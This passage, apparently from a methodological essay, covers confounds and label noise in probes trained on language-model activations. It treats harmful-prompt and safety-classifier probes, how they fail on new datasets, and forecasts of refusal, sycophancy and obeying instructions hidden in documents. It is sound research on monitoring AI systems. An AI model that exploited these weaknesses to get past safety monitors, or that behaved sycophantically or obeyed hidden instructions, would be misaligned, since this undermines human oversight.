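Todd and colleagues criticise only claims that a brain region represents something. In a passage quoted by Discover, they accept claims that a region's activity can predict a behaviour.

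### Corrections that backfire

Snoek and colleagues tested two common corrections for confounds by trying to predict gender from brain scans. Men's skulls have about 15% more internal volume on average, so a classifier can succeed by estimating brain size alone.

One correction is to discard people until brain size no longer differs between the groups. This made the scores too high. In simulations, the discarded cases tended to be the hardest to classify.

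The other correction, confound regression, keeps everyone and adjusts the features. For each feature x and confound c, the researcher fits a line and keeps only what the line doesn't explain:

adjusted x = x − (a + bc)

Fitting a and b on the whole dataset made the scores too low, sometimes significantly below chance. As an extreme example, suppose the confound is identical to the label and half of 100 items are refusals. The adjustment forces each feature to have the same average for refusals and answers over all 100 items. If refusals average 0.1 higher than answers on a feature in 80 balanced training items, they must average 0.4 lower in the 20 test items. The probe therefore learns the wrong direction for the test items. When Snoek and colleagues estimated a and b from the training part of each fold and applied them to the test part, the bias disappeared.

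Hamdan and colleagues also found that the adjustment can add information about the label to the features, even when researchers make it inside each fold. They used the label itself as the confound, so the adjustment should have removed all linear information about the label. But when a small decision tree predicted whether bank customers would take out a term deposit, its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the adjustment. When the researchers first shuffled the features, so that they contained no information about the label, the AUROC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

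The adjustment had put the label into the features. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.3 in one class and 0.2 in the other. Subtracting each class's average leaves values of −0.3 or 0.7 in the first class and −0.2 or 0.8 in the second. Both classes then average zero, so a linear probe finds no difference between them, but a decision tree can separate them perfectly with three cut-offs.

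Adjusting for the label should lower a classifier's score. On ten benchmark datasets, it did so for logistic regression, but it raised the scores of four nonlinear methods on between five and eight datasets each. With weaker simulated confounds, Hamdan and colleagues saw possible leakage on five of the ten datasets. This correction is therefore safer with linear probes than with neural ones. Ordinary activations rarely repeat a value exactly, but sparse-autoencoder features are zero for most items, so a nonlinear classifier could exploit these repeated zeros in the same way.

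A score that rises after the correction is a warning sign. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a case in which correcting for sex, age and education made predictions slightly better. The paper attributes this to leakage, which is more likely with many features. A score can also rise because the confound was hiding a real signal. To tell the difference, researchers can shuffle the features and repeat the correction. Any score above chance then comes from leakage, but this check missed known leakage in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations.

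### Predicting correctness in a looped model

Kirin (2026) encountered several confounds in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin trained linear probes on activations from these passes to predict whether an answer would be correct.

The first test used 170 GSM8K maths problems with four solutions each. A baseline using only length and confidence had an AUROC of 0.731. Adding activations raised it to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112).

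The probe was supposed to use only text before the answer. Kirin therefore cut each solution at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. A solution that never reached the correct number was always cut at the marker, so where the text ended depended on the label. The baseline could use this too, because one of its features was the length of the text before the cut.

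Repeating the procedure on 600 other problems revealed a second fault. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's software could read were correct. The original procedure had labelled 747 of 2,400 answers wrong although they were right. The gain of 0.066 may therefore come partly from predicting which solutions would reach the token limit.

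Kirin also used logic questions, which give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Activations added 0.111 over the baseline on 680 questions and 0.095 on 599 fresh ones. But questions that need more steps are harder, and the baseline didn't include the number of steps (the proof depth) or the prompt's length. With both included, the gain was 0.106 on the 680 questions but fell to 0.032 on the fresh ones, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

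The two estimates are compatible, because the 95% interval for the difference between them includes zero, running from about −0.01 to 0.16. The fresh result makes the gain uncertain but doesn't refute it. If the true gain is 0.032, detecting it with 80% power would take about eight times as many questions.

In an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line, so the probe could have been evaluating a finished answer. Even if the gain had been certain, it wouldn't have shown that the probe predicts correctness in advance.

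Kirin therefore moved the test to the first 48 tokens of reasoning and kept only answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for confidence and 0.686 for proof depth and prompt length together. On 1,164 further questions, with the analysis fixed in advance, a baseline using confidence and six facts about the question scored 0.681. Adding activations raised this to 0.734, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software happened to assign questions to folds.

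### Two answers to the same question

A baseline can control for difficulty only as well as the researcher can measure it. Kirin avoided this limit by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The prompt's activations are identical for both answers, but the first 48 tokens of reasoning differ.

The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this result, since it is the same for both answers in a pair.

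The answers still differ in other ways. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. A classifier using only the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe.

Early signs that the model is rushing to a wrong conclusion would be useful for a warning system, but they are weaker evidence that the activations contain a separate judgement of whether the reasoning is correct. The result may also be specific to this model and task. The probe picked the correct answer in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on another version of Ouro, and both figures are compatible with chance.

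### Harmful prompts and surface patterns

Researchers often train probes to detect harmful prompts by taking the harmful examples from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes this way on seven models, using Alpaca for the harmless prompts and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions for the harmful ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

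An accuracy near zero is far worse than guessing, so a shortage of training items can't explain it. The probes must have learned a difference that led to the wrong label on the new prompts. That difference may be the form of the prompts, since ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that separated questions from instructions would do very well on the original datasets and then classify nearly all the new harmful prompts as harmless.

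Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. Individual words also caused errors, with the probes classifying 40–80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

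The paraphrasing result could also have arisen because GPT-4o made the prompts sound more like Alpaca, in which case the probes would classify anything it rewrote as harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have tested this. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed cut-off instead of AUROC, so some of the failure on new datasets could come from a poorly placed cut-off.

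Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that probes trained on data like theirs learn surface patterns, but not their broader claim that this is inherent to probing. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, accuracy was at least 96.5% on every dataset. The models could therefore recognise harm, but the probes could succeed on the training data without using that information.

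### A case where the text was not enough

Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier using short word sequences nearly matched the probes on the original datasets. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, made the same comparison for three safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label a conversation as safe or unsafe. Their probes used a safety classifier's activations to predict whether its verdict was wrong under a developer's written policy. GPT-5-Nano supplied the correct verdicts by applying that policy.

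The most important errors were unsafe conversations that the classifier had passed as safe. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29–81% of them. A baseline trained the same way on the text alone caught 7–56%, at least 21.6 percentage points fewer than the probe in every combination.

The difference in targets may explain why the text did so much worse here. Wang and colleagues predicted a property of the prompt, while Sandoval and Topcu predicted a model's mistakes, using separate probes for safe and unsafe verdicts. Obvious harmful words are probably less useful among conversations that a classifier has already passed, because the classifier would usually have caught them.

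Sandoval and Topcu tuned the probe's penalty but not the text baseline's, which put the baseline at a disadvantage. The gap of more than 20 points is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

The comparison doesn't test the collapse on new datasets, because the training and test conversations came from the same collections. There is limited evidence on this from another experiment, in which Sandoval and Topcu gradually added harm categories that the probes hadn't trained on to a stream of ordinary conversations. An alarm based on the probes' error estimates went off in all 100 runs, compared with 14 of 90 runs without added harm. The new categories still came from the same dataset, so a probe could have relied on that dataset's style.

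### Features that the model uses

A correlation between an internal feature and a behaviour is more likely to hold when the prompts change if the model depends on that feature to produce the behaviour. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks. One task asks whether an item's price falls between two limits, and to answer correctly, the model has to compare the price with each limit.

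Huang and colleagues first located the part of the activation that holds an intermediate result, such as the outcome of a comparison. To do this, they copied parts of the activation from one prompt's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed as it should under the task's logic. To judge a new prompt, they then copied its intermediate result into several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model now gave the answers that this result implies for those prompts, it had probably solved the new prompt in its usual way. The researchers call this counterfactual simulation.

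They tested it on ten changes to the prompts, including typos, new wording and other languages. It had the highest AUROC on eight of them. The table shows two examples.

| AUROC | Price task, original | Price task, new currency format | Name task, original | Name task, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
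| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the three on the original price task, so a researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have chosen it.

Training an ordinary correctness probe on the causal part of the activation helped less. Its AUROC, averaged over the ten changes, was about 0.07 higher than that of a probe on the last prompt token, but it still fell to 0.69 with the new currency format. Much of the advantage therefore comes from checking the computation rather than learning from correctness labels.

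The method also requires researchers to know how the model solves the task. MMLU covers subjects from law to algebra, and Huang and colleagues knew little about how the model answers its questions beyond the step of choosing an option. On the original MMLU prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below confidence at 0.81. Nobody has a comparable description of how a model decides to refuse an arbitrary request.

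### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Compares items that share the confound but differ in behaviour | Other differences within the pairs remain |
| Grouped splits | Keeps related items together in training or test | Doesn't remove a confound that runs through all groups |
| Testing within strata | Scores the probe separately for each topic or level of difficulty | Needs both outcomes in each stratum |
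| Adjustment inside each fold | Subtracts what the confound explains, using training items to fit the line | Misses nonlinear effects and can leak with nonlinear probes |
| New distributions | Tests on prompts from elsewhere | The new prompts may share the confound |

In the medical example, testing within strata means computing one AUROC for the medical prompts and one for the rest. For a probe at chance, the standard error of their average is 0.023, compared with 0.018 for a single AUROC over all 1,000 prompts. Matching the precision of the single AUROC would take about 1.6 times as many prompts, which is worthwhile because testing within strata shows whether the probe detects anything besides topic. However, a topic on which the model refuses every prompt contributes nothing, because it has no answers to compare with the refusals.

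Testing within strata exposes a confound but doesn't stop the probe from learning it. The researcher can prevent that by balancing the training items. Keeping 100 refusals and 100 answers from each topic makes topic useless as a predictor, but leaves only 400 of the 1,000 prompts. Choosing at random which refusals and answers to discard from each topic avoids favouring the easy ones. Matching each refusal with an answer to a nearly identical prompt controls for more confounds at once, including length and template, but such pairs are harder to find.

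Grouped splits prevent a probe from scoring well by recognising items related to those it trained on, but they can leave confounds in place. Grootswagers and colleagues showed each volunteer 48 pictures 32 times each, so they tested the classifier only on pictures it hadn't trained on. Kirin's earlier results were too high partly because items built from the same source were in both the training and test data. Splitting by question fixed that error but left difficulty as a confound, because hard questions in the training data resemble hard questions in the test data. Splitting by prompt wouldn't have removed the confound in Wang and colleagues' data, because their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

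Adjusting for a confound inside each fold keeps all the items, so it suits small studies. For topic, this means subtracting each topic's average activation, estimated from the training items. The researcher must have measured a confound to adjust for it, match on it or test within its strata.

Only a test on new distributions can reveal a confound that nobody thought of, and only if the confound and the behaviour are not correlated in the same way in the new prompts. If the model again refused 80% of medical prompts and 20% of the rest, the topic probe would still be 80% accurate. Its accuracy would fall to 50% if the model refused half of each group, and to 20% if the model refused 20% of medical prompts and 80% of the rest.

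## Can cleaner labels or better-chosen items replace more items?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. A probe that reads the model's activations on the prompt can at best predict the probability of refusal, and the label from a single run is a noisy measure of that probability.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt was run 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the label from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0,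 where the model always takes the most probable token, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

The noise also varied with the topic. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. By that measure, 89% of 112 requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

### What a noisy label does to a correlation

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. For a yes-or-no label from one run per item, it is

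R₁ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

where p is an item's probability of the behaviour and m is the average of p over all items. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts 82% of the time and the other half 18% of the time. Then Var(p) is 0.10, m(1 − m) is 0.25, and R₁ is 0.4.

Reliability depends on both the noise and how much the items differ. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* points out that a measure can show a robust effect in a group without reliably capturing differences between its members. If a model refuses each prompt in a set 90% of the time, its refusal rate is easy to measure, but R₁ is zero and a probe on the prompt has no differences between prompts to predict.

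Unreliable measurements weaken correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of label)

Running the same prompt twice gives almost exactly the same activation, so a prompt probe's reliability is close to 1 and only the label's reliability matters. With a label reliability of R₁ = 0.4, even a perfect predictor has a correlation of at most √0.4, or 0.63, with the labels. In the example above, a probe that output every prompt's exact probability would have an AUROC of only 0.82.

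Averaging k runs per item raises the reliability according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

With five runs, the reliability is 2 / 2.6, or 0.77, and the highest possible correlation is 0.88.

Noisy labels lower every predictor's correlation by the same factor. This may explain why the linear probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GPT-OSS-20B did worse at higher reasoning effort, which they attribute to less accessible information in the activations. From low to high effort, the probe's correlation with the success rate fell by 31%, from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlations for two predictors that don't use activations fell by similar proportions, with word count down 40%, from 0.42 to 0.25, and question length down 37%, from 0.30 to 0.19. A model that solves more problems may have success rates that vary less between problems, which would make labels from five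 runs less reliable.

Always taking the most probable token removes nearly all the randomness from the label. Lugoloobi and colleagues say this is probably why their probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84 for single deterministic answers and 0.76 for the majority answer of five random runs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was lower for deterministic answers (0.68) than for majority answers (0.85), so the advantage isn't general. A deterministic label also describes only the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable token, which may differ from what users see.

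### New items or repeated runs?

Suppose a researcher can afford 200 runs and wants to detect a true correlation of 0.3 between a probe's score and the probability of refusal. With n items and k runs on each, the expected correlation is roughly 0.3 × √(n × R_k) standard errors above zero. Since n = 200/k, the quantity under the root is

n × R_k = 200R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is largest when k = 1. If a new item requires nothing beyond its run, running a new item is always better than repeating an old one.

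The answer changes if items are expensive to write or check. The table assumes R₁ = 0.4. In its last two columns, each new item costs as much as ten runs, and the budget covers 200 items with one run each.

| Runs per item | Highest possible correlation | Items, if new items are free | Power | Items, if each costs ten runs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 200 | 77% | 200 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 100 | 62% | 183 | 87% |
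| 5 | 0.88 | 40 | 37% | 147 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 20 | 22% | 110 | 84% |

If a new item costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per item is about

k = √(c(1 − R₁) / R₁)

For c = 10, this gives four runs when R₁ is 0.4 and nine or ten when R₁ is 0.1. Repeats are therefore most useful when labels are noisy and good prompts are scarce.

A researcher who uses single runs can still estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √R₁. To estimate R₁, the researcher only needs to run a random subset of the items twice and correlate the two sets of labels. The correction also widens the interval: with 200 items, an observed correlation of 0.19 ± 0.13 becomes 0.30 ± 0.21.

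Researchers can also check predicted probabilities against individual runs. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and each run's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If a model solves a problem in three runs out of ten, a prediction of 0.3 scores 0.21 and a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. Even the best possible prediction doesn't reach zero here, because the outcomes are random.

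### Two attempts to predict probabilities

Two studies from June 2026 labelled items with probabilities estimated from repeated runs. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They ran each prompt ten times. Depending on the model and behaviour, the model showed the behaviour in some runs but not others on 23–88% of prompts.

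They then cut each response after every sentence and let the model finish it at least ten times from each cut. The share of these completions that showed the behaviour became the label for that point. They trained a linear probe on 100 prompts to predict this label from the activation at the end of the sentence, and tested it on another 100.

For refusal, sycophancy and hidden instructions, the probe's predicted probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. For three multiple-choice behaviours, such as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, it was typically off by 0.2 to 0.3. The probe was right 64–91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. In every setting, its average error was smaller than that of guessing randomly or always predicting the dataset's average, but Kortukov and colleagues didn't compare it with a predictor that reads the text.

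Part of the error comes from the labels. If the true probability is 0.5, the share observed in ten completions is off by 0.12 on average, so a perfect probe would appear to have that much error. Although there are many test sentences, they come from only 100 prompts, so each accuracy is probably uncertain by several percentage points. The test also includes sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible.

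Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used far more prompts. In one task, their forecaster read a single response from OLMo-3-7B-Think and predicted how likely the model was to give the same answer again. They ran 4,500 prompts ten times each. The forecaster was a copy of OLMo that they retrained in full for the task, so it could learn much more than a probe on fixed activations.

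On 225 test prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and measured consistency was 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.66. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same responses without training on the task, both reached about 0.31. The probability OLMo assigned to its own answer had a rank correlation of 0.13 with measured consistency.

These totals combine three datasets on which the predictors performed very differently:

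| Rank correlation | Forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | OLMo's answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Maths | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The forecaster's clear advantage was on logic questions. On fact-checking, Claude did about as well without training, and the answer probability wasn't far behind.

Levy and colleagues also trained a small network on OLMo's activations without changing OLMo, which is close to ordinary probing. The small network reached 0.475, while a network with OLMo's design but random starting weights reached 0.477 after full training. This test therefore provides no evidence that OLMo's fixed activations offered more than a new network could learn from the text. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little.

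### Mistakes by judges and rounding by hardware

Repeated runs don't remove every kind of noise. Larsen had two language models judge the same replies, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62. The choice of judge also changed the main result. For Llama, one judge gave more than one label to 32% of prompts, and the other did so for 27%.

If two judges each mislabelled a random 6% of replies as refusals or answers, they would agree about 89% of the time. With equal numbers of refusals and answers, these errors would lower every correlation with the label by 12%. Further runs of the judges average out random errors like these, but don't help if a judge always mistakes a polite partial answer for a refusal. A probe may then learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

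Hardware is a smaller source of noise. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on how many prompts it handles at once (the batch size), which changes the rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes to detect sentiment or spam from three models' activations, then varied the batch size and number format and counted how often a probe classified the same item differently.

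Only 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes on the last token of the prompt, compared with 2.8% for probes on the 20th generated token. Nearly all of these changes occurred where the model had written different text. When the generated tokens differed between runs, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% when they matched. With a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone made the generated text differ by the 20th token for 25% of items, whereas with 32-bit numbers it never changed a token.

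Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a prompt probe's input but can affect its labels, even at temperature 0. At that setting, 5–12% of prompts in Larsen's data still received more than one label, partly because of the judge. Average scores can barely move even when individual verdicts change. In Khatri's tests at the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 points and AUROC by 0.0005, because verdicts changed about equally often in both directions. Behaviour is usually harder to predict than spam, so more of a behaviour probe's scores will lie near the cut-off, where rounding can change the verdict.

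### Longer scans and more reliable tests

Brain-imaging researchers face the same choice between more people and better measurements of each person. Ooi and colleagues modelled how prediction accuracy depends on the number of people, N, and the minutes of scanning per person, T. The error in their model has one part proportional to 1/N and another to 1/(NT). Longer scans reduce only the second part, just as repeated runs reduce label noise but not the error from having few prompts.

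For scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scan time helped almost as much as doubling the number of people. After that, the number of people mattered more. For example, scanning 700 people for 14 minutes each gave a correlation of 0.45, while scanning 200 people for 58 minutes each gave 0.40.

Longer scans can still save money because recruiting and testing each person has a fixed cost. When that cost was $500 or $1,000, 30-minute scans were the most economical on average and cost 22% less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. In one example with a budget of $1 million, raising the fixed cost from $500 to $5,000 increased the best scan time from about 35 minutes to 159 minutes. For the same reason, repeating runs on each prompt makes more sense when prompts are expensive.

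Noise in the behavioural score is more like noise in a model's label. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* (2024), Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues added random noise to reliable measures and tried to predict the noisy versions from brain scans. Lowering the reliability of a combined cognitive ability score from 0.9 to 0.6 cut the explained variance from 23% to 12%. The attenuation formula alone predicts a fall only to about 15%. The rest of the drop probably occurred because a model trained on noisy scores also learns worse weights.

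Gell and colleagues also found that age could be predicted about as accurately with 652 people at a reliability of 0.81 (15% of variance explained) as with the full sample, which had up to 4,450 people for training, at a reliability of 0.49 (14%). They conclude that only highly reliable measures benefit fully from larger samples.

However, the noise in the ages lowered the test score as well as the quality of the training data. Dividing the explained variance by the reliability gives a rough estimate of how well each model predicted people's actual age. This gives 19% for the small, reliable sample and 29% for the large, noisy one, so the larger sample probably produced the better model. For probes, this suggests training on many single-run labels and either using repeated runs to label the test items or correcting the test score for reliability.

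### Choosing items that differ more

Selecting items that differ more in the behaviour can also make an effect easier to detect. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (*Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, 2024) drew samples from the UK Biobank and measured the link between age and grey matter volume. The effect was 60% larger in samples with many young and old people and few in between than in samples made up mostly of people near the middle of the age range. The first kind of sample needed fewer than 100 people to replicate the link 80% of the time, compared with about 200 for the second.

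Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to cognitive scores, mental health and other traits in a dataset of children. Wider variation strengthened 72% of the links with brain measures, and more than half became at least 1.4 times as strong. The method can fail when the relation isn't steadily upward or downward. For example, if a brain measure peaks in middle age, a sample of only the youngest and oldest people could miss the relation.

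A researcher could run a large pool of prompts through a language model once or twice each, then select more of the prompts that the model seems to refuse almost always or almost never. The selected prompts differ more in their probability of refusal, so their labels are more reliable. Selecting prompts that the model refuses only some of the time has the opposite effect. If every prompt has a refusal probability near 50%, a probe on the prompt has almost nothing to predict.

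Keeping only the extreme prompts increases power but also inflates the AUROC. Suppose the prompts' tendency to produce a refusal follows a bell curve, and a probe's output has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The probe's AUROC for separating the upper half of the prompts from the lower half is about 0.73. If the researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, the same probe's AUROC rises to 0.84. Ashok and May selected items this way when they kept only the top and bottom quarters of the perplexity scores.

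Levy and colleagues selected items for a second task, predicting how much removing part of a prompt would change OLMo's answer. They kept only prompts on which OLMo gave the same answer in at least 70% of runs, so that the labels would reflect the removal and not random variation. The forecaster's rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore applies to prompts with fairly stable answers, while a deployed model would also receive prompts with unstable ones.

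Using the same runs to select items and to label them adds a further error. If a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, it has about an 11% chance of refusing every time in ten runs, and the prompt will then look like one it always refuses. Using fresh runs for the final labels avoids this.

Kang and colleagues note that weighting can recover the effect size for the whole population. If the researcher tests one in ten of the borderline prompts and all of the extreme ones, each borderline prompt tested should count ten times in the probe's score. This works only if the sample contains some borderline prompts, and giving a few prompts large weights makes the estimate less precise.
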